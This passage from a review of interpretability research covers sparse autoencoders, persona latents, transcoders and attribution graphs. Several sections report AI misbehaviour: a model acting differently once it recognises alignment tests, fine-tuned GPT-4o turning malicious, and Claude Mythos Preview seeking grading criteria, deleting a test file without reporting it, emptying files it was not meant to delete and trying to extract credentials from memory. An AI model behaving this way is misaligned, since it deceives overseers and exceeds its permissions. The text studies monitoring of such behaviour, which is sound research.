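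It gave another example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in alignment tests largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind's researchers say that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier. They acknowledge that such a direction could itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour, though they doubt it did here.

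The team still considered SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. It also cited a study by Nguyen and co-workers as a counterexample to its view of SAE classifiers. In that study, SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, although not on English text alone. Team members disagreed about how much open-ended basic research the field should do, and conceded that their approach might miss some breakthroughs.

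### Gemma Scope 2 and 2026

Later in December 2025, the team released its largest set of SAEs so far. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input, for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The models have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and the largest SAEs have about a million latents. The team said the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters (quoted in Open Source For You, *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*).

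Although the release is large, it fits the March decision. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeats that it has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs and says it hopes the tools will be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues mostly combined existing designs. They used Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, and fine-tuned the SAEs for chat models on replies those models had written.

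They also applied an aggressive form of the March post's penalty on frequently firing latents and eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. For some settings, the release includes SAEs trained from several random seeds, so other researchers can check which latents reappear.

McDougall and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, firing frequency, interpretability and the size of the circuits that the tools produce. They did not test the SAEs against simple baselines on a practical task, but listed this among the problems they hoped others would work on. By May 2026, researchers elsewhere were citing the release, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

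Meanwhile, Google began using probes, the simpler method. The March 2025 post had suggested that linear probes could monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) credited a group at Google with adding probes to Gemini models in public use. Two members of the interpretability team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, have since examined a newer method, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. In March 2026, they and Arya Jakkli published *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post cited in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026).

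## Where have sparse autoencoders proved useful?

Three months after Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research, Peng, Movva and colleagues defended the method in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). They accept that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

In detection, steering and unlearning, a researcher names a concept and then applies the method to it, whereas in discovery the researcher uses the method to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline and learn that surprise does. Surprise is a familiar idea, and Peng and colleagues would call it unknown only because the researcher could not have named it as the answer in advance.

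### Why having no labels can help

Researchers can use an SAE to find concepts that nobody chose in advance, by searching its latents for concepts that meet some criterion, such as predicting clicks. They cannot do this with a linear probe, or with a concept bottleneck model, which makes predictions using a list of human concepts that a person or a language model has to write first.

Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Suppose a latent for questions fires on only 60 of the 100 headlines that contain a question. It would miss 40% of them if used as a detector, but it could still suggest the idea that questions attract clicks. A person or a language model can then label all the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE.

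This check can remove false ideas but can't supply any that the SAE missed. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results partly to the fact that a reconstruction carries less information than the original activation. The same limit applies to discovery, where it is harder to notice because nobody knows what the SAE should have found.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction to explain existing positive and negative results, so the fact that it fits those results is weak evidence for it. By Lakatos's criteria, the distinction would count as progress only if it led to new predictions that turned out to be correct. One such prediction would be that SAEs will beat other ways of generating ideas on problems nobody has tried yet.

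### Hypotheses from labelled text

One of the positive results behind the distinction came from Movva and co-workers, who used SAEs in 2025 to generate hypotheses from collections of text with a known outcome, such as headlines and their engagement figures. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their method in three steps:

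1. An SAE converts each document's embedding, a vector that represents the whole text, into a list of latent strengths.
2. A statistical model selects the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model compares documents that strongly activate a selected latent with documents that do not activate it, and writes a hypothesis about the difference.

The second step can use LASSO, a form of regression that chooses weights w to minimise

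(y_1 − w · z_1)² + … + (y_n − w · z_n)² + μ(|w_1| + … + |w_m|)

Here y_i is the outcome for document i, z_i is the list of latent strengths for that document, and μ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, which leaves a short list of latents to interpret. Researchers can use other statistical models at this step, including ones that control for known factors.

Movva and co-workers compared the method with selecting numbers directly from the embeddings, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling and counting short phrases. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and that human raters found them more helpful. The baselines are strong, although the method's designers ran the comparison. The result shows that latents can describe text usefully, but it gives little evidence about whether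 a language model computes with them.

A long list of candidates also produces false leads. If a researcher uses the usual 5% threshold to test 10,000 latents that have no connection with the outcome, about 500 will appear significant. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends combining large-scale hypothesis generation with equally large-scale testing. Because an SAE learns without labels, it can be trained on a separate collection of text, which fixes the list of candidates before anyone looks at the outcomes. Researchers then know how many tests to correct for.

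Movva and co-workers used such methods to search the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They found that raters often preferred toxic answers and often marked down answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses latents to find signs of AI-written text, then builds classifiers from those signs. Developers can act on either kind of finding without trusting the SAE, because people can check the findings in the text.

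### OpenAI's persona latents

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer becomes malicious more generally. Betley and co-workers discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

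To find out what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's original training text. They then narrowed down the latents as follows:

1. They measured each latent's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 or so with the largest increases.
2. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the 40 that made it most malicious.
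3. They adjusted the steering strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
4. They read the passages on which those ten fire most strongly.

The most powerful latent fires on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed malice in fine-tuned models. Several other latents respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

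This explanation is progressive by Lakatos's standard because it led to findings beyond the original puzzle. The toxic persona latent also distinguished jailbreaks that ask a model to play an unrestricted character from ordinary prompts (AUC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUC 0.93). In addition, the latent's activity rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the misalignment test detected anything. The test detected misalignment only once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

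The case for needing an SAE is weaker. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions, but they are describing their experience, not a measured comparison. An obvious alternative to test would be the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Some of the evidence for personas also came from reading a model's written reasoning. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, references to a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared there. Fixing the misalignment did not require an SAE either, since further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

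Wang and colleagues also describe their task as relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could test for it automatically and were comparing models separated by only a short period of training. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues asked teams to find a model's hidden objective, which is closer to the harder problem of looking for unknown misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues made their task harder by ranking the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone reading the top 100 descriptions would have seen all four, but showing which latents caused the misbehaviour still required the test.

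*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) builds on this approach. It takes the 200 latents with the largest increases in each subject, then selects by hand those whose descriptions involve jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or sarcasm. Because the researchers are mostly looking for what earlier studies found, the selection is a weaker test of whether the method can discover something new.

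### Comparing two models

Wang and colleagues compared activations, but researchers can also use SAEs to compare what models write. Peng and colleagues describe how Tjuatja and Neubig compared two versions of OLMo 2, an openly available language model. The 13-billion-parameter version was better than the 7-billion-parameter one at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generated hypotheses about how chatbots' answers differ, including whether they ask the user for more context or contain corrupted characters. These differences are easy to verify by counting. A fair test of the SAE's contribution would also have a language model compare the same answers directly.

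Comparing activations is harder after extensive training, because an SAE trained on the original model may not suit the new one. Wang and colleagues suggest that crosscoders might then be necessary. agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes crosscoders as SAEs trained on several models at once, which can show which concepts the models share.

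Crosscoders can, however, make a concept that both models represent appear to belong to only one. Suppose each latent has a separate direction for each model, and the sparsity penalty grows with the size of the latent's contribution to each model. By the earlier shrinkage calculation, a contribution of size a becomes a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, contributions of 2 to the first model and 0.1 to the second become 1.8 and 0, so the latent appears to belong only to the first. Researchers can check for this error by training a linear probe for the concept on the second model.

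### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 document describing how the model was tested, Anthropic reports using an SAE to look for worrying behaviour during training. An automated process used contrasting examples to find latents for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The researchers added other latents they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

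They flagged a transcript if the highest activation of one of these latents was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, so that the team could discard cases where the model was only reading or writing fiction about a concept. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

This use falls on both sides of Peng and colleagues' boundary, because Anthropic mostly chose the concepts in advance but did not know which episodes it would find. In one episode, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt fired as it considered doing so. Anthropic's researchers worried that rewarding such a workaround could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions. They sometimes fixed training problems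 they found this way.

These findings show that the monitoring was useful, but Anthropic does not compare it with linear probes or with a language model reading the same transcripts, so it is unclear how much the SAE itself contributed.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic uses SAEs alongside other methods, with results less favourable to SAEs. To study why the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the team steered it with SAE latents and with directions computed from contrasting examples. The groups it reports as having reliable effects are directions for emotions and personality traits, all computed from contrasting examples. For instance, steering towards calm made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. When the team tried to explain how training had changed such behaviour, it had little success with latents but traced some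 cases by searching the training data for key phrases.

The SAE also missed something important that another method found. The model was told to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files, but it deleted a test file and did not mention this in its report. SAE latents suggested that the model represented the deletion as breaking a rule. Activation verbalisers, language models trained to describe activations in words, described concern about a grader on roughly 10% of tokens. Anthropic found no latent for this concern and suspected that its SAE was too small to learn one. Verbalisers can invent details, but Anthropic trusted this result because the idea recurred on so many tokens. The case illustrates the limit on discovery, since someone relying on the SAE alone would not have known that anything was missing.

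### A latent's label is not its function

Another experiment in the card shows why researchers cannot use a latent's description to predict what changing the latent will do. A user had asked Claude Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A latent that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired periodically during the episode.

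Suppressing this latent made the model search less for credentials, because it pursued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the latent also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. The first result counts against the idea that the latent worked as a warning, since suppressing a warning should have made the model more aggressive. Anthropic's account of the model's internals includes no experiment in which suppressing a latent for security risks had that effect.

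Suppressing and strengthening the latent could both reduce searching if the latent makes the model more likely to consider a search and also more likely to refuse. Suppose the chance of a search is the chance that the model considers it multiplied by the chance that it does not refuse. Without steering, this might be 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Suppressing the latent could change it to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and strengthening it could change it to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Anthropic offers an explanation of this kind. In some other settings, its researchers found that moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, while higher strengths led mostly to refusals.

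Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined the problem more generally in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same latent j in many contexts c and recorded the change in the model's scores for the next token:

Δ_j(c) = φ(reconstruction without j) − φ(full reconstruction)

Here φ is the rest of the model, which converts an activation into a score for each possible token. Both terms use a reconstruction, so replacing the original activation does not distort the comparison. If a latent had one fixed effect, these changes would point in the same direction in every context. They rarely did in any of the three SAE designs tested.

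The effects were more orderly for latents linked to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, although they usually still covered several directions. Latents linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had much more scattered effects. These latents may still have a consistent function, since one that helps the model copy should favour "apple" in one prompt and "river" in another. Its label may be accurate even if it is useless for steering the model towards any particular word.

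Changing a model's activations along a direction can have a predictable effect and still mislead researchers about how the model normally produces its output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and co-workers in which one part of a direction tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other part could affect the output but was normally inactive. Changing the activation along this direction altered the answer by a route the model did not ordinarily use. The toxic persona latent is less open to this objection, because its activity rose during fine-tuning and subtracting it reduced the resulting misbehaviour.

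### How strong is the case for discovery?

Of the main successes described here, only hypothesis generation has a measured advantage over several serious alternatives. This result supports the weak core of the SAE programme, though only for analysing text. The persona latents are the best evidence that SAEs can reveal something new about a model, since they led to confirmed predictions. To show that researchers needed the SAE, a study would have to give comparable teams the same model and the same time, provide an SAE to only some of them, and compare how many teams found the problem with and without it.

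## Are transcoders and attribution graphs an advance or a repair?

An SAE describes what is present in a model at one point, but not how the model computed it. SAE researchers had hoped from the start to connect latents into circuits, and by 2024 several groups were trying. This work produced the transcoder, a sparse network that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. It also produced the attribution graph, a diagram of how much latents influenced each other and the output on one prompt. In 2025, Anthropic combined the two to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model.

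### Circuits built from SAE latents

In 2024, Sam Marks and co-workers connected SAE latents into what they called sparse feature circuits. They estimated how much each latent contributed to a chosen output and kept the most important ones. They also added error nodes for the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that readers can see how much of the output depends on what the SAE missed.

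Connections between SAE latents are hard to generalise because of the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. In a typical layer, attention copies information between tokens, then an MLP processes each token separately with its neurons. Suppose an SAE latent before the MLP adds 2 to a neuron's input, and the neuron passes on only positive totals. If the rest of the input is 1, the latent raises the neuron's output from 1 to 3. If the rest is −3, the total is still negative and the latent has no effect. The link between a latent before the MLP and one after it therefore changes from prompt to prompt.

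*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a latent for Polish surnames. Researchers might find that this latent helps to activate another latent after the MLP on one prompt. They couldn't tell from that prompt whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish latent always has this effect. Averaging over many prompts would give a general answer but hide what happened on any one of them.

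### What a transcoder learns

Dunefsky and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the MLP. Their transcoder receives the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output, using few latents:

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z_1(x) + … + z_m(x))

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z_i(x) is the strength of latent i. An SAE trained on the same MLP's output would take MLP(x) as input and reconstruct it, so it could succeed without learning anything about how the MLP works.

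Each transcoder latent has an input direction e, which determines how strongly it fires, and an output direction d, which it adds to the model's activations. The direct contribution of a latent s to a latent t in a later layer, at the same token, is

z_s × (d_s · e_t)

The strength z_s depends on the prompt. The overlap d_s · e_t depends only on the trained weights, so researchers can look up the connection without running the model on any text. No neurons stand between the two latents because the transcoders replace the MLPs. The formula leaves out indirect routes through other latents, and routes through attention need a separate calculation.

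Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on randomly chosen latents in GPT-2 Small, guessing what each one does without reading any text on which it fires. They traced one latent's connections back to earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fires on semicolons between academic citations, and they were right when they checked the text. The prediction was risky, although concrete latents like this one may be easier to trace than abstract ones.

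The same team rated latents blind to check whether transcoders are harder to interpret than SAEs. They judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable, which is too small a difference to matter. Transcoders also matched or beat SAEs on sparsity and accuracy in three models, though that comparison is slightly biased towards transcoders because the team had tuned the learning rate on them.

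A study of how GPT-2 Small completes dates gave a more mixed result. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model predicts a later year. A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of this ability in one layer, while it took many more neurons to do the same. But performance fell sharply when the researchers added the 24th latent, which promoted all years about equally. They reported results with and without this latent. Leaving it out gives a cleaner account of the circuit, but they had no reason to do so before they saw the drop.

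### Better scores and a dense shortcut

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made a larger comparison. They also proposed skip transcoders, which add a direct linear map from input to output:

f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

The table gives results with 32 active latents per token. The interpretability score, a form of auto-interpretation, is the percentage of passages that the scoring model sorts correctly. The other columns show how much prediction loss rises when the sparse network is spliced into the model.

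| Model | Interpretability, SAE | Interpretability, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia 160M, an ordinary transcoder scored 78.7% for interpretability but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. On this model, most of the gain in interpretability came from the new training target, while the gain in accuracy came from the skip connection. The skip connection is not sparse, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it to future work. So part of the improvement comes from moving some of the computation out of the latents and into the skip connection.

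Some faults of SAEs carried over to transcoders. Paulo and colleagues found about as much feature absorption in both, although their measurements were noisy. They expected this, since transcoders have a different prediction target but use the same kind of sparse training. They suggest that Matryoshka training might help both.

The experiments with random models showed that interpretability scores cannot establish whether latents match a model's real units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this more directly in a language model whose MLPs were built from 8,192 known units, with only a few active at once. Transcoders beat SAEs on every metric, at two sparsity levels and also with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training. The SAE could have represented the correct dictionary, so lack of capacity does not explain its failure. The paper's explanation is that an SAE only needs to find some sparse code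 for an output it is given, while a transcoder has to predict from the input which units will fire.

This is good evidence that the new target helps when a model is sparse. But the MLPs in this testbed compute the same kind of function as a TopK transcoder, which gives transcoders an advantage. Ordinary MLPs may not work this way.

### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to all of a model's MLPs. Their cross-layer transcoder has latents at every layer. Each latent reads the residual stream at its own layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

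ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

where a_j is the list of latent strengths at layer j and W_(j→ℓ) holds the directions that those latents write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The cross-layer design shortens the paths in attribution graphs. Models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another, and separate transcoders represent each repetition with a new latent. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. However, on the same kind of prompt, separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph hid this interaction, so it misdescribes the model if the model really works that way.

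Ameisen and colleagues substituted the latents for all the MLPs and called the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million latents gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token. The reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

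A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining an answer, so the team builds a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Keep these patterns fixed, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.
2. Replace the MLPs with the latents, and add back the difference between the real and reconstructed outputs as error nodes.
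3. Draw an edge from each active latent, input token and error node to the latents and outputs it directly affects.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.
5. Group latents that play similar roles by hand, and label each group.

The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

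### A graph with three latents

Suppose a graph has three latents, for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin", all at one token. Two dimensions are enough to show how the edges work:

- "Dallas" fires at strength 2 and has output direction (0.9, 0.2).
- "Texas" has input direction (1, 0) and output direction (0, 1).
- "Say Austin" has input direction (0, 1).

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For "Dallas" and "Texas", it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, so the edge is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If "Texas" has no other inputs and no threshold, it fires at 1.8. Its output direction overlaps fully with the input direction of "say Austin", so the edge between them is 1.8 × 1 = 1.8. "Dallas" also has a direct edge to "say Austin" of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

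The latents therefore predict a strength of 2.2 for "say Austin". If the measured strength is 2.5, an error node supplies the missing 0.3. If the latents had predicted only 0.5, the error node would have supplied 2, and the total would still have been correct. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace where that part of the answer came from.

For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node to add up to 1. They put these shares in a matrix A and add up the influence along paths of every length:

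B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, "Texas" supplies 1.8/2.5, or 72%, of the input to "say Austin". "Dallas" directly supplies 16%, and the error node supplies the other 12%. "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas", so the total influence of "Dallas" is 16% + 72% = 88%. In a real graph, the team keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually removes 90% of the nodes.

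Researchers can also use the graph to predict what happens when a latent is removed. Removing "Texas" should reduce "say Austin" from 2.5 to 0.7, and removing "Dallas" should reduce it to 0.3, since "Texas" would then stop firing too. These predictions have to be tested on the original model, which may behave differently, for example because other latents make up for the loss.

### Finding the capital in two steps

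In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that the state was Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph showed both routes, one through latents for Texas and a shortcut straight from Dallas.

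To test the first route, the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents. Activity fell in the Texas latents but hardly changed in those for naming a capital, as the graph predicted. When they then suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is stronger evidence than Templeton and colleagues had for the similar question about Kobe Bryant, because here the researchers predicted a specific new answer from changing an intermediate step. But earlier studies had already found two-step recall in language models by other methods, so the result confirmed a known kind of mechanism in a new model.

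### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The rhyme experiment was more surprising. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected it to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

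The team checked whether the model used these latents:

- Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made "habit" a more likely ending, and the model changed the words leading up to it.
- Steering towards "green" affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break, and not at any other token they tried.
- In 25 randomly chosen poems, they inserted latents for "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. The model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

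These results are good evidence that the model can choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it. The latents contributed to the discovery because nobody had designed the method to look for planned words. The team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, either the transcoder had missed them or the model had not planned.

### How much the interventions confirm

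Agreement between a graph and an intervention can be less informative than it looks. To change a cross-layer latent, the researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally after it. Direct effects within the fixed range agree with the graph automatically, so the intervention tests the graph only by showing whether later latents and the final answer change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the answer.

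The researchers also had a lot of freedom in how they intervened. In the methods paper, they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. Some state-capital swaps needed stronger steering than others. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse, because it mostly checks the direction of an effect on a whole group of latents.

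Their broader tests gave the graphs moderate support. Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. When they made the same change in the original model and its corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two models diverged substantially over more layers, and slightly more with larger dictionaries. A graph may therefore be wrong about a long chain of steps even if it is right about each short step.

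### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is subjective, because it depends on what they found satisfying. They published successful cases, and even those covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is error. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors add up along a path. If 80% of the input at each of three steps comes from known sources, only 0.8³, or 51%, can be traced through all three. With separate transcoders,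 the graph for the same prompt had similar completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

Sometimes the errors leave a model's behaviour unexplained. One prompt asked for malware in deliberately garbled text, and Haiku refused. The researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Safety researchers would particularly want to understand cases like this, but such cases may be especially hard for a transcoder because they differ from its training data.

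Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by looking back at what followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model looked there. Likewise, when Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model had recognised the correct date.

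Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention through pairs of latents. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum of terms, each involving one latent from each token. If 100 latents are active at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for a single attention head, the unit that computes one attention pattern. A pattern may also be spread over several heads. Other researchers have trained SAEs on attention outputs and used the latents to explain where heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues consider attention one of the most important problems for future work.

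Feature splitting is also a problem. The team wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. Grouping latents by hand gets around this for one prompt but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

Transcoders were supposed to reveal connections that don't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues could compute these connections for the cross-layer transcoder, but many made little sense. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so nearly all of them overlap slightly, and latents that never fire together can have a large connection. Templeton and colleagues had worried about this kind of interference in 2024.

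One remedy is to weight each connection by how strongly the two latents fire together:

V′ = V × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

Here V is the original connection between latents s and t, and a_s and a_t are how strongly they fire. If the two never fire together, V′ is zero. This reweighting made the connections of a latent for naming games much easier to understand. It also hides cases where one latent reliably suppresses another, since the two rarely fire together. The weights now depend on a sample of text, so they are no longer fully independent of the input.

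Arithmetic worked better. Most connections between latents active on two-digit sums were interpretable. For example, latents for adding 6 and 9, or 7 and 8, promoted a latent for numbers ending in 5. Transcoders have therefore done what was originally promised in at least one narrow subject.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers can now make attribution graphs with open tools such as *circuit-tracer*, which also lets users test the graphs by changing latents. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders. With transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, it reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. Training a transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. These results show that other researchers can reproduce the method on small models, but they don't show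 that the graphs are faithful to the models' computation.

Results on image models suggest that the approach is not specific to language. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders, without adding the errors back. The images kept their overall composition and style but lost fine details such as textures and small objects. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier worked nearly as well when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer at every position. Cross-layer and separate transcoders performed about equally, so the advantage Anthropic reported for the cross-layer design may not hold everywhere.

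High agreement can also encourage overly strong conclusions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the smallest lacked a certain memory circuit. The replacement for that model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, and the paper concludes that poor decomposition cannot explain the missing circuit. But a replacement can produce the right tokens by a different mechanism, so the agreement makes poor decomposition a less likely explanation without ruling it out.

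Better controls would help. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents automatically and compares steering a labelled group with steering the same number of random latents in each layer. A difference is therefore more likely to come from the concept than from the size of the disturbance. Researchers also need to agree on how to remove a component. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and co-workers, who found that seemingly minor differences in how researchers do this can change scores on existing measures of faithfulness a lot.

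### The case that this is progress

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders to solve a problem in tracing circuits, not to rescue SAEs from bad results on probing and steering. They published their study nine months before Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research. The problem followed from the programme's original plan to find features first and then work out how they interact, so in Lakatos's terms transcoders are not an unconnected addition.

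It also led to predictions that researchers could not make with SAEs alone. An SAE latent for Texas shows that the model represents Texas, while the graph lets researchers predict how the answer "Austin" will change if they replace the Texas latents with California ones. Training uses neither the swapped latents nor the resulting answers, so a successful prediction is use-novel evidence. The discovery that the model plans rhymes is stronger evidence because it contradicted what the researchers expected.

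In another example, Lindsey and colleagues studied the sum 36 + 59 and found a latent for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. The same latent fired in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to work out the publication year, 1995. When they replaced it with a latent for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected. But some interventions did not have the expected effect. In the original sum, suppressing the latents for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing those for the 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

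### The case that this is a repair

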